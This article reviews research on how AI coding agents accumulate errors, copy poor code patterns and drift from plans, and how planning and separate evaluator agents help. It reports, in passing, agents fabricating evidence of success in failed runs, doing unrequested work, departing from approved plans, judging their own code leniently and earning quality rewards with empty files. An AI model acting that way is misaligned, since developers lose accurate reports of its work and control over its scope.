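The formula assumes that the agent never repairs an error, but coding agents run their code, read the error messages and fix what they find. If the agent with 99% accuracy repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error in the code, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises to 90%.

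The formula also assumes that steps are independent. Suppose the agent stores invoice dates in the wrong time zone at step 5, and every later report relies on those dates. Under the formula, the task has already failed at step 5, so the later reports make no difference. In practice, the agent could still fix the dates, but the repair gets bigger with every report. The time an error goes unnoticed can therefore matter as much as the error rate.

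### Do errors lead to more errors?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether steps are independent, using a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

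To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and chose what share were wrong. A long history lowered accuracy somewhat even when every answer was right. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long, correct histories almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. This may be because language models learn to predict likely text, and a string of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another wrong answer.

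Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) also found that reasoning models recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that need step-by-step work, but less often on a logic test. Current coding agents mostly use reasoning models, so the original result probably overstates the problem for them. But Qwen3's reasoning never referred to its earlier answers, which may be why errors in them didn't lower its accuracy. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier work, because it has to build on the files it wrote.

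*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task where errors had lasting effects. Agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up values and saving them. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value. They then edited the history, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over, and measured how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries the models got right.

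| Version of the history | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original, plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

A history without errors always helped in the running-total task, but here it did harm when it hid an error, probably because the wrong value was still in the grid and the model had less reason to look for it. The same could happen in a coding session if a summary lists a broken export as finished. The note that helped included the right answer, so a note that only recorded the error would probably help less. Because the models took over other models' runs, the experiment doesn't show how they respond to their own mistakes.

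### When a run goes wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, tracked errors through command-line work, such as setting up a shared folder with the right permissions. They collected 3,843 runs by seven models in three harnesses and analysed 1,794 of them in detail (1,184 failures and 610 successes). A model drafted labels for these runs, and people checked them.

The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, but half of them had already gone wrong by step 7. The median point after which the agent never recovered was around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website in a project's folder. The command to enter the folder failed at step 2 without printing an error, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong place and found out only at step 23, when it tried to save the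 work in version control.

Unchecked assumptions like this one were the most common cause of failure, at 30.7%. Overall, in 57.9% of the failures the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%.

Agents made errors in successful runs too, and recovered from at least one in 71% of them. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Some of that difference is due to hindsight, because the researchers identified the decisive error in a failed run after seeing how the run ended.

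Once a run was beyond recovery, the agent usually kept going. The most wasteful behavior was trying to fix the wrong problem, which took up 39% of the steps after that point. In 26% of failed runs, the agent made up evidence that it had succeeded. A second model monitoring the runs live detected at most 28.8% of the failures.

These models were released in 2025 and solved only 19–45% of the tasks, depending on the harness. According to Snorkel AI's *Coding benchmarks for real-world software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra solves 87.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the same benchmark. Newer agents fail less often on such tasks, but a command-line task has a definite end at which a mistake usually shows up, while a poor design may produce no error message.

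### Losing a correct fix

Agents sometimes find the right place in the code but write the wrong fix. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 agent runs with the developers' fixes for the same issues, using a method called TRAJEVAL that checks whether the agent opened the right files, read the right functions and edited them. Among the five more capable models, including GPT-5, 60–69% of failures in two harnesses came after the agent had edited at least half of the functions that the developers changed.

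In most of these failures, though, the agent had not spoiled a good fix. The researchers sorted 914 of them, all from the SWE-Agent harness, and found that the agent had abandoned or overwritten its earlier progress in 39.7%, or 22.6% of all the harness's failures. In most of those cases, the agent had edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits survived, but those edits may never have been any good. The evidence is stronger for 97 cases in which an earlier edit closely resembled the developers' fix. In five of these, the agent had written the developers' exact fix and later destroyed it, and all five passed the tests when the researchers submitted the earlier version.

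Saving snapshots would have preserved those fixes, but the agent would also have needed to know which snapshot was good. Kim and colleagues tried using agreement between several parallel attempts as a signal. GPT-5's success rate rose by three percentage points, which could be luck (p = 0.08). The overall pattern was also weaker on PolyBench, a benchmark in four programming languages, where only 31% of GPT-5's failures were wrong fixes in the right place. More often, GPT-5 hadn't found the right functions.

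### One task after another

Errors that survive one task become part of the starting point for the next. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark first released as *EvoClaw*, divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. Agents either started each milestone from the developers' code or worked through them in sequence on their own code. The score combines two measures:

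recall = tests fixed / tests that should start passing

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if 20 tests should start passing and the agent fixes 16 of them but breaks 48 older ones, recall is 0.80, precision is 0.26 and the score is 0.39.

Agents scored above 80% when they started from the developers' code, but the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6, when they built on their own code. On the scikit-learn library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones in sequence.

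The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but regressions accumulated. Late in the sequence, most of Opus 4.6's failures came from earlier errors or from tests that could no longer run. Deng and colleagues don't think context overflow caused the regressions. In the Claude Code run they examined closely, compaction kept the context window from overflowing, and the agent reread the code after each summary.

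The low scores partly reflect how SWE-Milestone counts regressions. A milestone has about 17 tests that should start passing and more than 6,000 that should keep passing, so breaking fewer than 1% of the older tests is enough to make its precision very low. A model also traced failures back through Opus 4.6's runs, and about 57% of them began with ordinary logic errors rather than poor structure. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that bugs accumulate than that the design gets worse.

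### Copying what is already there

Coding agents read existing code before writing their own, and they tend to imitate it. Developers usually want this, because new code should match the project's names, file layout and error handling. But if the first report in the billing program reads the database directly instead of going through the shared invoice module, an agent writing the second report may take this as the project's normal method and do the same. If it does, an agent writing the third report will find two examples of direct access, and the shared module will look like the exception.

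Horthy blames this kind of imitation for the state of HumanLayer's codebase. OpenAI's engineers have seen Codex copy uneven patterns, so they schedule regular clean-ups. In SWE-Maintain, too, an agent copied its own faulty line-splitting code. Experiments outside software engineering show a similar tendency. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the conversation, and more than 75% of the mistakes made by seven open-weight models repeated those answers. Some would match by chance, since each question has only a few wrong options. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models repeating a command they have just seen fail.

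In one task from the NITR benchmark, described in *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to extend a C++ `add` function, first to whole numbers, then to two kinds of decimal number and finally to very large whole numbers. One general definition could handle all of them, but agents wrote a separate copy for each type in 17 of the 23 combinations of model and tool (a table in the paper gives 13). The researchers suggest that once the first copies exist, agents will keep adding more in later steps. They didn't test this, and an agent might have written the later copies even without the earlier ones.

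Imitating existing code can also help. In four of NITR's 21 problems, the existing code clearly showed where the change belonged, and at least 21 of the 23 combinations solved each one. But agents don't always follow a good example. In another problem, the agent had to make the program accept search filters typed as text, such as "status=open". It could have passed the text to the program's existing code for reading filters, but none of the 23 combinations solved the problem. NITR checks for duplicated logic partly by searching for particular pieces of text, so it may also have rejected some reasonable solutions.

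### Code that works and code that lasts

NITR runs ordinary tests and then checks the structure of the code, for example whether the agent has duplicated logic or made one part of the program depend on another unnecessarily. On average, the 23 combinations passed both sets of checks on 36.2% of problems. In another 13.3% of attempts, the code passed every test but failed the structural checks. This means about a quarter of the code that passed the tests was badly structured.

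In NITR, agents solved 53.5% of the problems that required a single change but only 20.6% of those that required several. Early mistakes may explain only part of that drop, because the longer problems also tested harder kinds of design. Keeping parts of a program independent was hardest, with 2 successes in 46 attempts. Current agents would probably do better, because the agents tested could read files but not run code, and newer models have since overtaken the best performers, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

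Senior SWE-bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI, measures the same gap on larger and more realistic tasks. A basic solve only has to behave correctly. A tasteful solve also has to satisfy AI judges that the code isn't bloated and follows the project's practices. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported these results in early July:

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves |
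|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 produced the most working solutions but the fewest tasteful ones, so skill at passing tests doesn't guarantee good design. Later that month, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 62.1% on basic solves and 34.7% on tasteful ones. About 44% of its working solutions therefore fell short on quality.

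Snorkel AI now lists Opus 5.5 first, with 39.3% tasteful solves, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8% and Fable 5.1 with 34.7%. The list doesn't include their basic rates, so the gap between basic and tasteful rates may have grown or shrunk. The results also depend heavily on how the benchmark is run. GPT-5.5's tasteful rate rose from 15.9% to 29.5% in July, after Snorkel AI changed the judges and tasks and began running each model three times. The benchmark has no score for human programmers, and some of their working solutions would surely fail the same judges.

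### What training rewards

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a standard way to train these agents. The model attempts a task, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For fixing issues in real projects, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using the results of the project's tests as the main reward whenever tests are available.

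In one common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. A passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failing one gets 0, and the credit for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average. For example, if a model writes the monthly billing report four times and two versions pass, the average reward is 0.5. Both passing versions get a credit of +0.5, even if one uses the shared currency function and the other contains a copy of it. The attempt ends before anyone has to maintain the two copies, so that extra work never affects the reward.

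This explains why training on tests would fail to discourage poor design, but not why it would encourage it. Training might encourage poor design if shortcuts are also less likely to break the code. Reorganising code can break something, as in the Java patches that were less likely to compile if they contained a refactoring. Copying a function leaves the original intact, so a model that learns only from passing tests might come to prefer copying. None of the benchmarks above tests this, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways besides their rewards. Published training methods may also differ from those used to train commercial agents.

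SWE-Milestone offers weak evidence that improving a model on separate tasks may not help with long projects, as Deng and colleagues suggest. GPT 5.2-Codex, a version of GPT 5.2 specialised for coding, scored 13.5% on the chained milestones, while the general model scored 23.3%. But the next coding version, GPT 5.3-Codex, scored 28.9%, so specialisation doesn't always lower scores.

Training may not be the only cause. Models also learn from human code, which contains plenty of duplication, and most users request features without mentioning design. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, could merge duplicated code but seldom did unless the prompt made it responsible for the design.

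### Training on quality as well

A more direct test is to change the reward. Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a small model to make smaller edits by penalising extra changes. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a broader measure of quality when training a much larger model, Xiaomi's 310-billion-parameter MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

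Their method, Gagar, still uses tests to decide which attempts pass. A separate agent then inspects the code, runs checks of its own and ranks the passing attempts. It considers whether the approach suits the problem, whether the change is precise and no larger than necessary, whether it has side effects, and whether it fits the project's conventions. Each passing attempt gets a weight based on its rank:

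new credit = old credit × weight / average weight of the passing attempts

In the billing example, the version that uses the shared function might get a weight of 1 and the version with the copy a weight of 0.5. Their credits then change from 0.5 each to 0.67 and 0.33, so the total credit for passing stays the same. When the researchers instead reduced the credit for weaker solutions without giving it to better ones, the model's runs quickly grew longer and its test results became unstable.

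Compared with training on tests alone, Gagar raised the model's pass rate on DeepSWE later in training, and the model took fewer turns on both DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro. Rewarding quality therefore didn't make the model's code less likely to work. But both benchmarks consist of separate tasks, so these results don't show whether a codebase built by the model would be easier to extend after fifty changes.

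Tests remain necessary even when the aim is better design. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes models that, when scored only on quality, earned high scores by producing empty files or only comments. The review found no well-documented study that trained a coding model with a learned reward for maintainability and then measured the result with independent tools.

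## Plans and specifications as limits on what gets built

Only AI companies can change the training of commercial models, but any developer can write down, before an agent starts, what it should and shouldn't build. In experiments, plans written by people helped agents finish long tasks. Prompts that told agents to plan, or to avoid sloppy code, made programs tidier, but in most cases fewer of the programs were fully correct. A plan does little good if the agent departs from it, or if the person who approves it doesn't understand it.

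### What a useful plan contains

A useful plan states the goal, what to leave out, how the new code connects to the old, the order of work and how to tell when the job is finished. In the billing example, the developer asked for a spreadsheet button, and the agent also built a PDF export and a settings page. This plan would have ruled out both:

| Part of the plan | Plan for the invoice export |
|---|---|
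| Goal | A button on the invoice page downloads the user's invoices as a spreadsheet |
| Exclusions | No PDF or other formats, no settings page, no changes to how the program stores invoices |
| Interfaces | One new function, `export_invoices(invoices)`, which uses the existing currency function. No existing function changes its inputs |
| Order of work | 1. A test with three invoices. 2. The export function. 3. The button |
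| Test of completion | All old and new tests pass, and clicking the button downloads a file with three rows. Then stop |

The goal alone would not have prevented the PDF export, because an agent could reasonably guess that people who export invoices also want PDFs. The tests wouldn't have prevented it either, since the program passes them with or without the extra feature. The test of completion guards against building too little, because the agent can't call the job done while the button does nothing.

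Nobody can list every unwanted feature in advance, so the developer might add a general rule that anything outside the plan needs approval. The agent could then suggest a PDF export without building it.

A plan can be used to limit what an agent builds in several ways. The simplest is to have the agent read the plan at the start, though its influence may fade as the context window fills. A person can insist on approving the plan before the agent edits anything. The harness can split the plan into tasks and hand them out one at a time, as Anthropic's harness did with its feature list. A person or program can also compare each change with the plan and reject any that go beyond it, such as a patch that adds `pdf_export.py` when the plan doesn't include PDF export.

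### Plan modes and specification-first tools

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent can read the project but not change it. In Claude Code, according to a course page by Anthropic, the agent can't edit files until an engineer accepts the plan. The page's sample plan lists one risk, which is that another service accepts only 50 requests per second, so the new panel must store results for reuse. As proof of the work, the plan lists tests for the four states a claim can be in and a screenshot that matches the approved design. Engineers approve routine changes themselves, while a tech lead or architect approves riskier ones. This approval covers the whole plan, unlike permission to run an individual command.

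Google's plan mode also asks the developer questions before it proposes a strategy (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describes a "living design document" that contains the scope, the main decisions and the reasons for them. The agent updates the document if the requirements change during the session.

Specification-first tools begin with a description of what the software should do. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, which divides the work into commands. With `/specify`, the developer describes what to build and why, and the agent writes a full specification. With `/plan`, the developer gives the technical direction and the agent writes an implementation plan. The `/tasks` command turns both documents into a list of tasks, which the agent carries out. According to *Spec-Driven Development*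 (2026), people review and refine the result of each phase before the next begins. The same paper describes Amazon's Kiro, which has similar stages, and Tessl, where developers maintain only the specification and the tool regenerates the code from it.

Specification-first tools have spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories, almost all of them first committed in 2025 or later. There is much less evidence that the tools work. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) ran a Spec Kit workflow 128 times on 32 features. Checking the documents from each phase against the actual repository raised a language model's rating of the results by 0.15 points on a five-point quality scale. Both versions of the workflow began with a specification, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is better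 than an ordinary request.

A plan mode controls when editing starts, but it does not by itself keep later edits within the plan. Spec Kit has a similar limitation. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), which compares six such frameworks, describes Spec Kit's biggest weakness as its reliance on the agent to interpret the documents well.

### Whether agents keep to their plans

Users often complain that agents depart from plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. In 11.5% of the reports, the agent had departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 7.5%, it had done work outside the task. These are percentages of complaints, not of tasks, and they include complaints about agents that do work other than coding.

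Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents followed a standard plan for fixing bugs: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch it and check the patch. Their score combines three measures:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity starts at 1 and falls if the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. For example, an agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result skips two of the plan's four phases. Its coverage and order are both 0.5, its fidelity is 1 and its compliance is 0.63.

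In 21,120 runs with four models and eight variations of the plan, the models often skipped or reordered phases. All four still fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Repeating it every five steps improved their success rates, which suggests that its influence fades during a session. The models tested, which included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, are weaker than current ones, and the plan was a general method for fixing bugs that set no limits on what to build.

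Enforcing a rule in software works better than stating it in a prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a system that turns written project rules into checks outside the model. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules when ContextCov enforced them and 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two loops that both had a limit of 30 iterations per phase. One phase reached 67 iterations when the limit was only in the prompt, but none exceeded 30 when the software enforced it. For the billing plan, a program could easily enforce a list of permitted files, but it would have difficulty detecting an unnecessary feature in one of them.

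### Telling the agent to plan

The cheapest way to get a plan is to ask the agent for one. Orlanski and colleagues tried this on SlopCodeBench, using three prompts:

- **Just-solve** is the benchmark's standard prompt, with no advice on quality.
- **Anti-slop** adds rules about style. It tells the agent to group related functions, avoid giant ones, and leave out unnecessary checks, comments and helper functions.
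- **Plan-first** tells the agent to plan what it needs to implement, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor it. It also repeats most of the anti-slop rules.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strictly solved | Core solved | Solved in isolation | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Just-solve | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 60.7% | 26.0% | $0.66 |
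| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 57.1% | 23.5% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 62.2% | 21.4% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Just-solve | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 23.5% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 61.2% | 25.5% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 63.3% | 25.0% | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Just-solve | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 28.1% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% | 24.0% | $1.68 |
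| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% | 24.0% | $1.61 |

Both longer prompts made every model's code less eroded and less verbose. GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.29 with the plan-first prompt and to 0.21 with the anti-slop prompt. Both results are below the human average, though splitting up functions may account for some of the drop.

The code started out better, but its quality measures still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that was better at the last stage than at the first.

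Strict scores fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. With plan-first, GPT 5.5 strictly solved 16 of the 196 stages, down from 29. Its core score barely changed, so it met the specifications' explicit requirements about as often as before, but it failed more of the tests for edge cases, errors and earlier features. The prompts may have contributed by discouraging "extra defensive checks", since the hidden tests include invalid input. The refactoring step could also have broken working code. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

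The drop may also be partly luck. The paper lists only one run for each of these combinations of model and prompt, and a single early bug can make a program fail every later stage.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of planning, because the plan-first prompt also contains style rules and an instruction to refactor. Those rules probably account for most of the improvement, since the anti-slop prompt has no planning step and improved the code more for all three models. The plan-first prompt has no instruction to save the plan or list what to leave out, and nobody reviewed the plans. Each stage started a fresh session, so an agent at stage 5 would usually have had no access to the plan from stage 1.

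### Plans written by people

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested plans that people supplied. The benchmark has 20 large programming tasks selected from about 1,000 university assignments and real workflows. The projects average more than 15,000 lines of code, and an expert would need over 1,000 minutes for a typical task. The best of nine agents fully solved 16.7% of the tasks.

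The share of tasks that stalled at less than 30% completion ranged from 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The abstract reports that most tasks stalled this early, but the detailed results show a share of more than half for only four of the nine agents.

Two agents then received three kinds of help. With self-correction, an agent got the test results and tried again, for up to three rounds. With a supplied plan, it got the key steps but no code. With interactive guidance, it could ask a person for help up to three times, and the person explained what to do next without writing the code.

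| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex: solved | Time (minutes) | Claude Opus 4.6: solved | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-correction | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Supplied plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Interactive guidance | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Test feedback more than doubled the success rate of GPT-5.3-Codex and more than tripled that of Opus 4.6, although the abstract calls the gains from self-correction "marginal". Supplied plans did better than test feedback by only 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points, less than one task out of 20. Plans had a clearer advantage in speed, cutting the agents' time by more than half. Combining a plan with guidance gave the best results, and agents asked for help slightly less often when they had a plan.

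These plans were probably better than most. Every task already had a solution written by a person, so the planners could know what would work. A developer starting an unfamiliar project doesn't have that advantage, and neither does an agent writing its own plan.

LongCLI-Bench also mainly shows that plans help agents that build too little. Its tests check whether the requested features work and the old ones still do, so an agent doesn't lower its score by adding an unrequested feature such as a PDF export. The evidence that written limits prevent extra work comes from simpler experiments, such as the one in which Claude Code went out of scope more often when it had no statement of what it was authorised to do.

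### Instruction files and the cost of extra rules

Many teams keep standing rules in a file that the agent reads in every session, usually called `AGENTS.md` or, for Claude Code, `CLAUDE.md`. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known ones. On the less well-known projects, files written by the developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21), and files written by the agents lowered it by about 2 points. Either change could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' files (p = 0.038). The agents' files raised costs by 20–23%, and the developers' by up to 19%.

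The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the higher cost. However, descriptions of how a project was organised didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success. Over 288 runs, Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. In the near misses, Khatri found that agents usually lacked the skill to implement the change, not knowledge of the project.

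A warning in one instruction file that the full test suite took over 20 minutes led Claude Code to run the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. Neither study measured whether instruction files keep agents within scope or make their code easier to maintain, which are the main reasons to put a plan in one.

Developers also have little evidence about how to write these files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that nobody had tested common advice, such as keeping `CLAUDE.md` under about 300 lines, in a controlled comparison. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which file length, the order of contents and conflicting instructions had no significant effect on how well agents followed the file. It also cites a study in which explicit prohibitions were the only individual rules that improved performance,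 and randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had selected.

Detailed rules can therefore raise costs, and perhaps make the agent's work less correct, without a clear benefit. So it makes sense to keep them few, as Gloaguen and colleagues recommend, and to leave out anything the agent can learn from the project itself. If the developer doesn't want a PDF export, that belongs in the plan, because the agent can't learn it from the code.

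### When the plan is wrong

A bad plan can be worse than none, because the agent may follow it. Liu and colleagues found that removing the reproduction or checking phase from their plan generally did more harm than removing the whole plan. This is partly because DeepSeek-R1 began producing malformed commands in hundreds of runs when the plan changed. The standard plan also sometimes caused failures. It required models to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and when they wrote a faulty test, they kept changing the code to make the test pass. Without the plan, they skipped that test and fixed the bug.

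Outdated instructions can lead agents to break working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents with an instruction file that no longer matched the project. Codex rewrote existing code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of them. Claude Code never did this. One extra sentence of instruction raised the share of the agents' choices that matched the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting it.

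The billing plan could also cause the duplication it is meant to prevent. Suppose the currency function turns out to need another input to handle refunds. The plan forbids changing any existing function's inputs, so an agent that follows the plan might copy the function instead.

A plan should therefore include instructions for cases it doesn't fit. In the currency example, the agent should stop, explain the conflict and propose a change to the plan. Interactive guidance in LongCLI-Bench worked in a similar way, and JetBrains' living document gives the agent somewhere to record the new decision. A fixed plan is riskiest in exploratory work, where the developer learns what to build partly by building it. In such work, planning only the next small step is safer than planning the whole program in detail.

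### When people approve plans they don't understand

Approval is only useful if the person can judge the plan. In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), the programmer Jochen Lillich describes connecting a small website to Twitch, a live-streaming service. His coding agent then proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. The task description included phrases such as "durable subscription ownership record" and "safe cleanup tombstone". Lillich writes that he didn't understand a single word, but he liked the idea of resilience and approved the task.

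The agent worked for hours, but a separate agent reviewed the result and found it too flawed to save. Lillich told the coding agent to split the task into smaller pieces and try again. It produced a lot of new code, with tests that even covered the case where Twitch issues an access token but the website fails to store it. After a day of work, he asked for a review of whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining it, and the review found that it wasn't.

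Splitting the task made the agent better at building something the website didn't need. The new tests couldn't reveal this because they checked the code against the same unnecessary requirements. When Lillich asked what had gone wrong, the agent attributed the problem to its own use of terminology from distributed systems (programs that run across many computers). That is plausible, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

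Studies outside programming have found similar problems with approval. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), which used everyday tasks, some participants didn't notice that the travel itinerary an agent chose conflicted with their instructions. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), which used formal planning problems, found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model revised it, although they were no better at judging whether it was correct. Revision may therefore make a developer more confident without improving the plan.

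Anthropic suggests sending risky plans to an architect, which helps in a company that has one. A developer working alone can ask the agent what users would notice if it didn't build the feature, and refuse to approve the plan until the answer makes sense. Lillich could also have asked for his final review before approving the task. In some harnesses, a separate evaluator and the coding agent similarly agree on what each piece of work should deliver before coding starts.

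## Separate evaluator agents

A definition of "done" helps only if somebody checks the finished work against it. Some harnesses give this job to a second agent because models judge code leniently when they have just written it, as controlled experiments show. The second agent tests each piece of work and sends it back if it falls short. There is less evidence that this leads to better software, and most of it comes from demonstrations by Anthropic and Cursor, which both sell coding agents.

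### Why an agent misjudges its own code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. Sometimes the model rated a patch in the conversation where it had written it, and sometimes in a fresh conversation where the patch appeared to come from a user. The researchers then ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked.

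When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, it scored a working patch higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it rated the patch in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Most of the drop came from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

The bias seems to depend on where the patch appears rather than on whether the model knows who wrote it. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch barely changed its rating. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. However, the bias mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch, even if the conversation presented it as the rater's own.

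A fresh session of the same model may therefore be enough to avoid most of this bias. *Style, Not Self* (2026) also supports this. Most models asked to pick out their own solutions to short Python problems chose the longer solution, and a model that can't recognise its own code has little chance to favour it.

Khullar and colleagues used single patches and models that are now old, so the bias could be larger or smaller after hours of work. In a long session, an agent may also check its work against its own misreading of the request. If the billing agent takes "export their invoices" to mean only paid invoices, it will look for the paid invoices and find them. A second agent that sees the request and the running program, but not the first agent's reasoning, is more likely to notice that the unpaid ones are missing. If both agents run on the same model, though, they may misread the request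 in the same way.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

At Anthropic, Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle the question. Rajasekaran's answer was a harness with three agents, which first ran on Opus 4.5 and worked like this:

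1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It leaves out detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them.
2. The generator takes one feature from the specification for the next "sprint", or short block of work. It proposes what to build and how to verify it.
3. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents revise it until they agree. Anthropic calls the result a sprint contract.
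4. The generator writes the code, checks it and hands it over.
5. The evaluator tests the running app and either passes the sprint or returns it with a description of the faults.

The agents communicate by writing files for each other. Before the generator writes any code, the contract turns a general description into behaviour that the evaluator can test. For the billing export, the contract might require a file with three rows for a customer with two paid invoices and one unpaid invoice. That would expose the misunderstanding about unpaid invoices before it affected the code.

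The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the app as a user would. It also tests the server and checks what the app has stored in its database. It can therefore catch a button that looks right but does nothing, which an agent reading the code might miss.

The evaluator then scores the work for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint fails if any score falls below its threshold. Suppose each threshold is 6. An app that scores 9 for depth, 9 for design, 8 for code quality and 3 for functionality would fail on functionality, even though its average is 7.25.

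### The game-maker comparison

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full harness. Each was to build a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for character images, character behaviours and a mode for playing the games.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
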